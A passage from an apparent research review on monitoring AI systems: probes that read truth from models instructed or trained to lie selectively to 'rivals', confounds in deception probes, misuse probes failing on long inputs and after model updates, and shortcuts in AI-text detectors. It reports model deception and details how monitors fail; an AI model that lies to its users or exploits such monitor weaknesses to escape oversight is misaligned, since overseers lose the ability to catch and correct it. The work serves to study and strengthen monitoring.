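The mixed-context probe was trained on about 700 examples and the ally-fitted probe on about 350, and Jayabahu didn't compare them at equal size. Adding more ally trials would have left the two labels identical, so the difference in training size is unlikely to explain the rise from 0.006 to 1.000. But the mixed-context probe had also seen labelled examples of the kind of trial it was tested on. The comparison shows that a linear probe can still read the true bit from the activations of a model that lies about it, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from separating the labels.

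A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may just be reading a copy of that text, which it can do as early as layer 4. Jayabahu therefore built a version in which the model must work out the bit. For example, the prompt might give the lengths of two queues and say that the bit is 1 if the first is shorter. On Gemma 2 9B, the mixed-context probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, so it wasn't copying a stated value. However, this model had only been instructed to lie. It lied on 54.5% of rival trials and answered allies correctly only 73.3% of the time. Jayabahu also tried three times to train a model by reward to lie selectively about an inferred bit, and all three attempts failed. The strongest result, a perfect probe on a model that always lies to rivals, therefore exists only for a bit stated in the prompt.

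A probe can also read the bit even if the model doesn't use it. Jayabahu added each probe's direction to the instructed Gemma model's activations at layer 32, varying the strength and sign, and measured how often the model answered rivals truthfully when the bit was 1. The ally-fitted direction, which was worse at reading the truth, moved this share between 16% and 93%, while the mixed-context direction moved it only between 37% and 52%. The ally-fitted direction would be expected to have more influence if its probe had partly learned the answer itself, but the experiment can't distinguish this from other causes because it pushed every trial the same way.

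### Refitting the probe for each condition

Researchers often compare a model before and after training, or under different prompts, and fit a new probe each time. A change in the score can then come from the model or from the new probe. Jayabahu tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the weights fixed and using 15 versions of an instruction about rivals. The versions ranged from a suggestion to consider whether revealing the value was wise to a demand to lie on every request.

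Probes refitted on ally trials for each version of the instruction had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A frozen probe, fitted once under a reference version, scored from 0.875 to 1.000 on the other 14 versions. The gap was largest for the strictest instruction, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so the usual check gave no reason to prefer either. Someone who saw only the refitted probes' scores might have concluded that stricter wording made the model hide the truth, even though the frozen probe could still detect it.

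A frozen probe can also mislead. Jayabahu applied a mixed-context probe fitted on stated bits to inferred bits in a rewarded Gemma model. Its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000, so the information was present but the old direction no longer matched it. Reporting both scores is safer because a difference between them shows that the result depends on how the probe was fitted.

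### Confounds in ordinary training data

Jayabahu's game makes two labels coincide by design, but labels can also coincide in ordinary datasets. For instance, whether an answer is correct usually matches whether the model judges it correct. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) looked for cases where the two differ. Four models answered maths and film questions several times each, and Lu kept one correct and one incorrect answer per question. Each model then judged whether its own kept answers were right, and Lu dropped the ones it was unsure about.

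Lu computed a direction from the average difference in activations between correct and incorrect answers, without using the models' judgements. Lu fitted it on one subject, then tested it on the other using only wrong answers that the model endorsed and correct answers that it rejected. In all eight comparisons, the direction tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers higher, with an AUROC of 0.567 to 0.874. Correctness and the model's judgement are opposites on these cases, so the direction scored 0.126 to 0.433 as a detector of correctness. Because Lu selected cases where the model confidently disagreed with the correct label, the result doesn't show how common such cases are. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the detector's purpose. A lie detector arguably should follow the model's judgement, because a sincere mistake isn't a lie, but a detector of false answers should not.

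Instruction-pair probes, which learn to tell an honest instruction from a deceptive one, have a confound that can be measured without any probe. If the two instructions are equally common and a model lies at rate h under the honest one and d under the deceptive one, the instruction label agrees with the label "the model lied" at the rate

½ × [(1 − h) + d]

Jayabahu found rates of 11.8% and 68.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, which gives an agreement of about 0.785. Gemma 2 9B obeyed both instructions every time, so its agreement was 1 and the labels were indistinguishable. In another test, Jayabahu inserted replies that stated no value and so couldn't be lies. Probes still identified the instruction with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.95 on new trials and new wordings. A probe can therefore score highly on instruction pairs even when there are no lies to detect.

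Deception probes can also learn to detect whether an answer follows instructions instead of whether it is honest. Von Klinski and colleagues wrote arithmetic questions with a formatting rule, such as putting the answer in square brackets. The correct answer broke the rule, as in "(13)" for 7 + 6, and the wrong answer followed it, as in "[11]". They tested nine probes based on earlier work on Llama 3.3 70B. Eight had an AUROC below 0.4, meaning they tended to rate the wrong answer that followed the rule as more truthful. The ninth scored 0.956 but ranked every pair backwards in a different test.

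### Training data that separates the labels

The probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained to separate truth from obedience scored 1.000 on the formatting test and on two others, which check whether a probe confuses truth with likely text or with a character's beliefs. They had designed the training data to prevent these confusions, so the perfect scores mainly show that the design worked. A result on Gemma 4 31B suggests that other confounds remain. On that model, the follow-up probe from Cooney and colleagues, which uses the question "Did you lie?", passed all three tests almost perfectly, but its AUROC was 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same prompt to play a character.

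Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, applied the same principle to a much larger dataset of 163,016 transcripts. Many of these contain an honest or deceptive answer followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Replying "Yes" is honest after an honest answer and a lie after a deceptive one, and "No" is the reverse. The dataset contains all four combinations, so a probe can't get the label from the first answer or the reply alone and has to use the relation between them. Where models had generated their own lies, Hollinsworth and colleagues added replies from other sources so that a probe couldn't use the origin of the text as a cue.

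Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested a probe trained on this dataset on two fine-tuned models that both deny having the same hidden goal, one lying and the other telling the truth. The probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The wording of the denials can't explain this result, but a difference between the models unrelated to lying could, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment. Hollinsworth and colleagues also report a test that avoids this problem, in which probes distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997.

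### What a score below chance means

When a truth probe scores far below 0.5 on a deceptive model, the model's activations must still contain something closely related to the truth. If they contained no trace of it, the score should be close to 0.5, but a probe that scores 0.006 would score 0.994 if its output were reversed. Such a low score is therefore not a sign that the model has learned to hide what it knows or no longer represents it.

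A probe that scores far below chance could be detecting the lie itself. When there are only two possible answers, the activations of a model that is about to give the false one also identify the true one by elimination. The low score therefore doesn't show whether the model has kept a separate record of the truth. In Jayabahu's game, the evidence that the true bit was still readable came from the mixed-context probe.

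The same caution applies to published scores such as the 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues measured on lies about known facts. Perfect aliasing is one possible cause, but Jayabahu didn't reproduce that experiment and doesn't claim to explain the score.

An operator also can't just reverse a probe whenever the model might be lying. The two rewarded Llama models in the table share a base model and a task, yet one ally-fitted probe scored 0.056 and the other 0.815, so reversing both would fix the first but make the second inaccurate. Deciding which probes to reverse requires deceptive examples with known labels, as does mixed-context fitting, and an operator may have none if nobody has yet caught the model lying.

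## Activation probes in production under long inputs and model updates

A probe with correct training labels can still fail in deployment if users send inputs much longer than the training examples, or if the developer updates the model that supplies its activations. Kramár and colleagues encountered the first problem while building the cyberattack probes for Gemini. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, but the main training set of 3,175 examples included no long inputs. The activations for many inputs of that length don't fit in the memory of the training hardware, and training cost 22 times as much in an experiment that included long inputs.

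### Why averaging fails on long inputs

A linear probe can give every token j a score s_j. The simplest way to combine the scores of n tokens is to average them:

score = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n

Suppose a probe scores suspicious tokens 1 and all others 0. An input with 20 suspicious tokens then has a mean score of 0.1 if it is 200 tokens long, but only 0.001 if it is 20,000 tokens long. A threshold of 0.05 would catch the short input and miss the long one.

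Kramár and colleagues built long test inputs by adding whole code repositories to short requests. They put the harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Harmless inputs contained the same kind of code, so a probe couldn't pass this test by detecting the source dataset. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and at that length 20 suspicious tokens raise an averaging probe's mean by about 0.00002. The averaging probe missed 13.7% of short harmful requests and 99.1% of long ones (229 of 231).

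An attention probe uses a weighted average, so it can make suspicious tokens count for more. A small neural network first converts each token's activations into a shorter list y_j. The probe has several heads, each with two lists of learned weights. One list, q, determines how much a token counts, and the other, v, determines its score:

head output = Σ_j exp(q·y_j) (v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j)

An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others and sums the results over all its heads to produce the final score. The weighting delays the dilution of suspicious tokens in a long input but doesn't prevent it. If each suspicious token counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one, 20 of them carry 92% of the total weight in a 200-token input, 9% in a 20,000-token input and 0.2% in a 900,000-token input. The attention probe missed 87.9% of the long harmful requests.

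### Maximums and rolling windows

Ordinary tokens can't dilute a maximum. One existing method trains a linear probe with the mean as usual, then replaces the mean with the highest value of a moving average, e_j = 0.5·s_j + 0.5·e_(j−1). MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues designed, takes the highest-scoring token for each head h and adds up the results:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

A probe that uses the maximum token score is more likely to flag a harmless input if the input is long, because each additional token is another chance to exceed the threshold. If one harmless token in 100,000 scored above the threshold, independently of the others, the probe would flag 0.2% of harmless 200-token inputs, 18% of harmless 20,000-token inputs and nearly all harmless 900,000-token inputs.

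The rolling-window probe is a compromise between the two. It computes an attention-weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. For one head, with a_j = exp(q·y_j) and both sums running over the ten tokens that end at t:

m_t = Σ a_j (v·y_j) / Σ a_j

score = max_t m_t

With equal weights over a ten-token window, one harmless token that scores 5 among zeros produces an average of 0.5. Ten suspicious tokens in a row that score 1 each produce an average of 1. A plain maximum would rank the harmless input higher, at 5 against 1.

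The table gives error rates as percentages. Kramár and colleagues set all the probes' thresholds using short prompts. In the harmful conversations, the malicious aim becomes apparent only over several turns, while the harmless ones are about cybersecurity throughout.

| Classifier | Short harmful requests missed | Long harmful requests missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
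|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.5 | 5.4 | 75.4 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
| Attention, with long training inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
| Rolling window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 19.7 |
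| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4 | 55.4 | 0.2 | 27.4 | 14.8 |

The rolling-window probe did nearly as well on long inputs as the attention probe trained on them, and it took less computation to train. Its advantage seems limited to inputs whose length differs from the training data. Kramár and colleagues found that the plain attention probe did slightly better than the rolling-window and MultiMax versions on 12 ordinary classification datasets, where the training and test inputs came from the same source.

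### Varied training data and help from a language model

Adding long training inputs cut the attention probe's miss rate on long harmful requests from 87.9% to 1.3%, but its miss rate on harmful conversations fell only from 35.9% to 29.3%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to work across many kinds of traffic. Their evidence for the importance of design is stronger. Their training set included only 41 harmful conversations, and they don't report results without them, so the benefit of adding them is unknown.

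Running a probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as asking a Gemini model to classify the same input. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the rolling-window probe with a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combined system passes inputs whose probe score is below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold and sends the rest to Flash.

The combination had a lower overall error than either classifier alone when it sent about 8% of inputs to Flash. Another setting beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. However, the confidence intervals for most settings overlap. Both points also come from a curve based on test results, so the best point on it is probably somewhat optimistic. Replacing Flash with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't help.

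The overall error is a weighted average that also includes deliberately disguised requests. Its formula weights false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50 and misses at 5, but the published totals, 2.04% for Flash and 2.64% for the rolling-window probe, match a weight of 2 for misses. The stated weight of 5 would give about 3.1% and 4.2%, putting the probe further behind Flash.

### Shortcut or wrong assumption?

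The averaging probe's failure on long inputs looks more like a wrong assumption than a shortcut, because averaging is part of the probe's design and wasn't learned from the data. Averaging in effect treats an input as harmful in proportion to the share of its text that is suspicious. This does little damage on short prompts, where the request makes up most of the text, but adding harmless code to a harmful request lowers the score without making the request acceptable.

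The attention probe's failure is closer to a shortcut. The probe succeeded after training on long inputs, which shows that its design can give suspicious tokens enough weight. The short training prompts didn't require that much weight, so a weighting that failed on long inputs fitted them just as well.

The moving-average results support this account of the linear probe. Changing how the token scores are combined reduced misses on long harmful requests from 99.1% to 1.7%, so the suspicious tokens must still have had high scores. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the best run of each, which may not have been the same run for both.

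However, false alarms on long harmless inputs also rose, from 0.5% to 13.5%. Some harmless passages evidently score highly too, and averaging had hidden them. The probe may have learned a token-level shortcut, such as treating security terms in ordinary code as signs of an attack, or a few high scores may be unavoidable among 900,000 tokens. Examining the passages that caused the false alarms would help decide between these explanations.

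A more direct test would place the same request in increasing amounts of neutral text and record both the token scores and the final score. If only the final score falls, the method of combining token scores causes the drop. If the request's token scores also fall, the model may represent the request differently in a long input, or the probe may depend on a cue such as the request's position. Length can also cause errors without a probe. Flash Lite, used without one, missed 11.4% of short harmful requests and 55.4% of long ones.

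The same test could show whether a probe uses length as a cue. If the neutral text's average score falls between those of a harmful and a harmless prompt, averaging would lower the harmful prompt's score and raise the harmless one's. A length cue would push both scores in the same direction.

### A simulated model update

After an update, a model can produce different activations for the same text. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this with a toxic-comment classifier. They trained a logistic regression on embeddings from two small Qwen models, using the last token's activations scaled to length 1. They then added random noise to the test embeddings and left the classifier unchanged.

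At a noise level of σ = 0.02, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50. The classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%, and its confidence was at least 80% in 72% of its errors. An operator who monitored only confidence could easily miss this failure.

Sahoo and colleagues describe their simulated shift as a rotation of about 1°, but their formula rotates the embedding by about 31°. It adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 entries, so the total length of the noise is about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding. Because random noise is nearly at right angles to the embedding, the angle of rotation is about arctan(0.6) ≈ 31°.

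The noise also differs from one comment to the next, whereas an update applies the same new weights to every input and can shift many activations in similar ways. Sahoo and colleagues also tested a shift in one fixed direction. Their formula implies that this should change all scores by nearly the same amount and barely affect the AUROC, yet they report that it also reduced performance to about chance. They caution that real updates may behave differently and list the size of the shifts in production as an open question. Their experiment is good evidence that strong random noise can make a linear classifier fail while it stays confident, but it is weak evidence about ordinary updates.

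### Real model updates

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested probes on real updates to two open-weight models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left 13.75% of probes with an AUROC below 0.70. Across all updates, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of cases for personal information probes and 36% for harmful request probes.

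The updated models' activations usually still contained the information the probes needed. When Duan retrained a sample of the probes on the updated models, they regained a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Another repair, realignment, uses unlabelled prompts to learn how to convert the new activations into the old format, so the original probe can use them. Realignment repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but the criterion was lenient, since Duan counted a case as repaired if it regained half its lost AUROC or reached an AUROC of 0.70. The probes for harmful requests did return to about their original 0.95.

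An update can also make a threshold wrong while barely changing the AUROC. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, took probes that detect harmful prompts, set their thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied them unchanged to updated versions of public models. In 18 tests on 16 updates, AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another test, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

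Eight of the ten increases came from replacing a base model with a fine-tuned version, which is a larger change than most updates to a deployed chatbot. Among the eight updates from one instruction-tuned model to another, the false positive rate more than doubled in one and fell by over 90% in another. Some of these updates also changed the text surrounding each prompt, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

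Duan found much larger losses in AUROC than Shire and Kim did, perhaps because the probes were built differently. Duan's probes had at most 700 training examples and used only the last token, while Shire and Kim used 3,200 examples for each probe, averaged over tokens and selected the best layer.

Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold to flag 1% of them. In the nine tests where they report this repair, it was enough to return the false positive rate to its target without new labels. Realignment alone was less reliable. With one way of fitting the conversion, it left the false positive rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by describing activations relative to a set of anchors, so that a probe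 depends less on one model's internal coordinates. According to Shire and Kim, this reduced the change in AUROC after updates.

All of these failures can occur even if the probe learned the right feature rather than a shortcut. The text and its correct label stay the same, but the probe's direction may no longer match the feature, or its threshold may be outdated. How often this happens in deployment depends on how operators maintain the probe. Shire and Kim assume that an operator leaves the probe and threshold unchanged after a model update, but they don't claim that any particular company does this.

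### Current use by AI developers

The probes in Gemini and the linear probe that screens Claude's traffic both look for misuse by users. Developers also want to use activations to detect misbehaviour by the models themselves, partly because models' written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that problems are harder to detect from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's.

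Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, which are more complex than linear probes. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

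## AI-text detectors that rely on line breaks and formatting

AI-text detectors need examples of both human and machine writing. Researchers usually scrape the human texts from websites or convert them from source files, but get the machine texts directly from a language model. *TextMachina* (2024), a paper about building datasets for detectors, lists differences that can distinguish the two, including length, character encoding and phrases such as "As an AI". Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that formatting alone separated human from machine texts almost perfectly in three benchmarks of scientific abstracts.

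The M4, SemEval-2024 and COLING-2025 benchmarks all include abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of research papers. The human-written abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, with a median line length of 76 characters. Most machine-written ones were a single block, with a median of about 480. In M4 and SemEval-2024, every human abstract also contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine abstracts. COLING-2025 no longer had this difference, but 90.6% of its human abstracts contained line breaks, compared with 26.3% of its machine abstracts. The three benchmarks aren't independent, since SemEval-2024 built on M4 and COLING-2025 extended SemEval-2024.

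Voznyuk and Grabovoy's surface baseline is a logistic regression on 27 features such as word length, punctuation and line breaks. It does not use the words themselves. A smaller version uses only the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes. The table gives the AUROC of the smaller version, then the macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the two classes) of the full baseline and of two language models fine-tuned on each benchmark. Normalising replaces line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces, and curly quotes and long dashes with plain ones.

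| Benchmark | Four formatting features (AUROC) | Surface baseline | Surface baseline, normalised text | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| M4 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 | 0.687 |
| COLING-2025 | 0.943 | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.995 | 0.773 |

The surface baseline beat all three detectors in Voznyuk and Grabovoy's main comparison, none of which scored above 0.868 on these benchmarks. RoBERTa, which they tested later, matched or beat the baseline. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps line breaks, while DeBERTa's discards them, and DeBERTa does about as well as the baseline on normalised text. Most of RoBERTa's lead therefore probably comes from formatting, and detector rankings on these benchmarks partly reflect how each detector handles whitespace.

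### Changing the format but not the words

These scores don't show whether a detector trained on other data uses the same cue. To test this, Voznyuk and Grabovoy normalised machine texts, then gave them the format of the human texts in the same dataset. They broke lines at lengths drawn from the human texts, and added double spaces, curly quotes and long dashes as often as the human texts had them. A program then checked that the original and edited versions had identical letters and digits in the same order. The placebo edit worked the same way but applied the format of the machine texts.

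Let x_H be a machine text in the human format and x_M the same text in the machine format. The net Artifact Reliance Score (ARS) uses only the machine texts that the detector originally flagged:

ARS = (share of x_H labelled human) − (share of x_M labelled human)

A weak detector flags few machine texts, perhaps mainly those with the most machine-like formatting, which the human format changes most. Voznyuk and Grabovoy's main measure therefore covers all machine texts and uses the detector's score s instead of its label. It is the average fall in score under the human format minus the average fall under the machine format. The original score cancels out, which leaves

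net fall in score = average of [ s(x_M) − s(x_H) ]

Here are invented scores for four machine texts and a detector with a threshold of 0.5:

| Text | Original | Human format | Machine format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The detector originally flags A, B and C. In the human format all three fall below the threshold, and in the machine format only C does, so the ARS is 3/3 − 1/3 = 0.67. Over all four texts, the average score is 0.55 in the machine format and 0.25 in the human format, a net fall of 0.30.

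Voznyuk and Grabovoy write in their abstract that re-wrapping reverses 20–27% of a detector's correct decisions. But in the body of the paper, the net share reversed is 42–58%, and 0.20–0.27 is the net fall in score.

### Results for three public detectors

Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested three detectors. One was released with HC3, an early collection of human and ChatGPT answers. The others were OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 text and RADAR, whose developers trained it against a paraphrasing program. The table gives the ARS as a percentage and the net fall in score. IDMGSP contains paper introductions, and CHEAT contains computer-science abstracts.

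| Dataset | HC3 detector, ARS | HC3 detector, fall | GPT-2 detector, ARS | GPT-2 detector, fall | RADAR, ARS | RADAR, fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024 arXiv | 45.3 | 0.200 | 34.3 | 0.137 | 17.7 | −0.006 |
| M4 arXiv | 57.9 | 0.267 | 23.0 | 0.121 | 5.4 | −0.019 |
| COLING-2025 arXiv | 42.3 | 0.207 | 34.7 | 0.138 | 11.5 | 0.013 |
| IDMGSP | −33.9 | −0.171 | −0.5 | −0.005 | 3.5 | 0.046 |
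| CHEAT | −1.6 | −0.010 | 0.4 | 0.000 | 0.0 | 0.001 |

The HC3 detector depended most on formatting. It wasn't a strong detector even before the edit, flagging only 183 of the 500 machine-written abstracts from M4. The edit reversed about 106 more of those decisions than the placebo did.

The pattern is reversed in IDMGSP, where line breaks appear in 24% of the machine introductions and none of the human ones. On this dataset, the machine format reversed 41.8% of the HC3 detector's correct decisions, while the human format reversed only 7.9%. This is strong evidence that the detector associates line breaks with human authorship, because its errors followed the line breaks even when they came from machine texts.

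RADAR's results are harder to interpret. Voznyuk and Grabovoy conclude that it doesn't rely on formatting, because its average score on the arXiv abstracts hardly moved. But the edit reversed 5% to 18% of its correct decisions. Machine abstracts already have roughly the machine format, so the placebo usually changes them less than the counterfactual edit does. The reversals may have happened simply because RADAR's scores vary more after a larger edit, rising for some texts and falling for others.

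When Voznyuk and Grabovoy made the reverse edit, giving human texts the machine format, each detector changed at most 2% of its correct decisions. The shortcut therefore makes these detectors miss machine texts much more often than it makes them flag human texts as machine-written.

The developers of the three detectors didn't train them on these benchmarks, so the detectors can't have learned the line-break cue there. Their training data may contain a similar cue, but Voznyuk and Grabovoy didn't examine that data.

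Across the study's ten datasets, the surface baseline's macro-F1 had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the HC3 detector's ARS. Voznyuk and Grabovoy recommend publishing the baseline's score with every new dataset as a warning. However, the method itself may produce part of the correlation, because the edits copy each dataset's own formats. In CHEAT, for example, human and machine texts have nearly the same format, so the counterfactual and placebo edits are almost identical and any detector's ARS will be close to zero.

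### Normalising the format before training

Removing the formatting cue from the training data forces a detector to learn other features. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained RoBERTa on each dataset and tested it on the others. After training on arXiv abstracts with their original formatting, it had a macro-F1 of 0.333 on each of four benchmarks without the cue, the same score as giving every text one label. Normalising the format before training raised the average to 0.652. Despite this large gain, the detector still transferred poorly, since random guessing scores about 0.5.

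The benefit across all ten datasets was small. Macro-F1 on other datasets rose from 0.662 to 0.692, while in-distribution macro-F1 fell from 0.981 to 0.907. The gap between the two shrank by a third, from 0.320 to 0.216, but about 70% of that came from the lower in-distribution score, which is a more realistic estimate of what the detector can do but doesn't reflect better transfer.

Reweighting did worse than normalising. Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave less weight to examples that the surface baseline could already classify. On the arXiv abstracts, the baseline was about 99% confident, so almost every example lost nearly all its weight. On SemEval-2024, the resulting detector gave every text the same label.

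### Real differences in style

The line breaks are a collection artifact. They differ because of how researchers gathered the texts, like the compression settings that separate some image datasets. Other datasets contain real differences in style. In CHEAT and GPABench2, another collection of abstracts, normalising the text barely changed the surface baseline's score. Human and machine abstracts in these collections differ in average word length, and a classifier that uses words and word pairs scores at least 0.99. A detector can legitimately use such differences, but they may be specific to one model and a few prompts, because ChatGPT wrote all the machine abstracts in both collections and those in GPABench2 came from only four prompt templates.

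A machine text's style also depends on the instructions given to the model. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) had the same models write Russian texts for the same tasks under different instructions, from a neutral specification to a request to avoid typical features of machine writing. Changing the instructions shifted all four measures of machine-likeness, lowering three and raising one. The way a text is prepared for a detector can also affect the verdict. In one of Kirichenko's tests, removing the emphasis markers left every character of the full text unchanged but altered which parts the software counted as headings. This changed a confident machine verdict to a human one for every model to which the test applied.

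In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (March 2026), Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 30 linguistic features and used SHAP to measure how much each feature contributed to a prediction. On PAN, a benchmark of essays, news and fiction, the most influential feature was the variety of parts of speech. On COLING-2025, whose full version covers many kinds of text, it was the number of paragraphs, followed by how well the text compresses.

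The paragraph count probably reflects line breaks rather than true paragraphs, because the software counted every non-empty stretch between line breaks as a paragraph. Human texts that the COLING classifier recognised correctly had a median of 17 paragraphs and 212 words, or about 12 words per paragraph, which is roughly the length of a wrapped line. Human texts that it wrongly flagged had a median of one paragraph. If the classifier depends on line breaks, removing them from a human text could cause it to flag the text as AI-written, an error that the three public detectors rarely made. Pudasaini and colleagues didn't test this by editing texts.

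The same classifier had an F1 of about 0.80 even though it flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74%) as machine-written. F1 for the machine class can stay high despite such errors because it doesn't count correctly identified human texts. With this mix of texts, a program that flagged everything would score 0.77. The four classifiers trained on PAN scored at least 0.95 on PAN, but none exceeded 0.77 on COLING.

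Results on newer models also depended on the training data. The best classifier from PAN missed 23.3% of texts by GPT-5.2 and 0.4% of texts by Gemini 3 Pro, while the best classifier from COLING missed 3.4% and 18.4%, respectively.

### Good rankings and bad thresholds

A detector can usually rank machine texts above human ones in an unfamiliar domain and still flag most of the human texts. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on nine of the ten domains in MAGE, a large collection that includes news, reviews and stories, and tested it on the tenth. They repeated this until each domain had been held out once. The average AUROC was 0.934, but the detectors gave 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts (60.4%) a machine score of at least 0.95.

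Both results are possible because AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks texts, not on the threshold. Shen and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each new domain so that the detector would flag 1% of that domain's human texts. With these thresholds, it caught 58.8% of machine texts on average, compared with 80.1% in-distribution. An operator would need known human texts from the new domain to set such a threshold.

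Even with a well-placed threshold, a detector may miss most machine-written texts if it has to keep false positives low. A detector trained on the MIRAGE benchmark had an AUROC of 0.920 on another benchmark, FAID, but caught only 4.2% of the machine-written texts at a false positive rate of 1%. Training on several benchmarks together helped but didn't solve the problem.

Shen and colleagues then adapted the MAGE detector using ten human and ten machine texts from each new domain. This raised the average share of machine texts caught from 58.8% to 62.5%, and combining the adapted detector with the original raised it to 69.0%. They chose the combination method by comparing results in these settings, so the 69.0% figure may be somewhat optimistic. They don't identify which cues caused the false alarms, so their study is evidence of domain shift but not of a particular shortcut.

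Human writing also changes over time. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) trained a detector on sentences from scientific abstracts published in 2010 and on machine rewrites of them. The detector wrongly flagged 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 and 26.6% of those from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Updating the human training data is difficult now because recent texts may be machine-written.

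Detectors can also miss text written by new language models. After GPT-5.4 was released in March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that the commercial detector Pangram labelled only 34% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as written or assisted by AI. Pangram reported catching 99.5% of the model's texts in its own test. The results may differ because the two tests used different prompts and text lengths. Pangram's May update did much better on Ren and colleagues' abstracts.

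### Non-native English writers

The claim that detectors are biased against people writing in a second language goes back to *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by US eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the US essays as machine-written.

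Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens) )

The sum runs over the N tokens of the text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Machine text tends to have low perplexity, but text by a person with a limited vocabulary can too. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the rest.

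To test this explanation, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the share flagged fell to 11.8%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the US essays, the share flagged rose to 56.7%. The detectors may have been partly right about the simplified essays, since these did contain machine-written wording. The fall for the TOEFL essays is harder to explain that way, because adding ChatGPT's wording made detectors less likely to flag them.

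The comparison between the two groups has other weaknesses. The writers had different assignments and probably different ages. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that the samples were small and that most of the detectors used GPT-2, an old model. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, whose detector was not among the seven, responded that its tool showed a significant gap only on texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words.

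Later evidence suggests the effect depends on the language. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) measured log-perplexity with a newer model and found the same gap in Liang and colleagues' essays. The TOEFL essays averaged 2.50 and the US ones 2.99. In Czech the gap reversed, with non-native writers averaging 3.48 and native pupils 3.19. A limited vocabulary makes a text easier to predict, but grammatical errors make it harder. Al Ali and colleagues suggest that errors matter more in Czech because its word forms are more complex.

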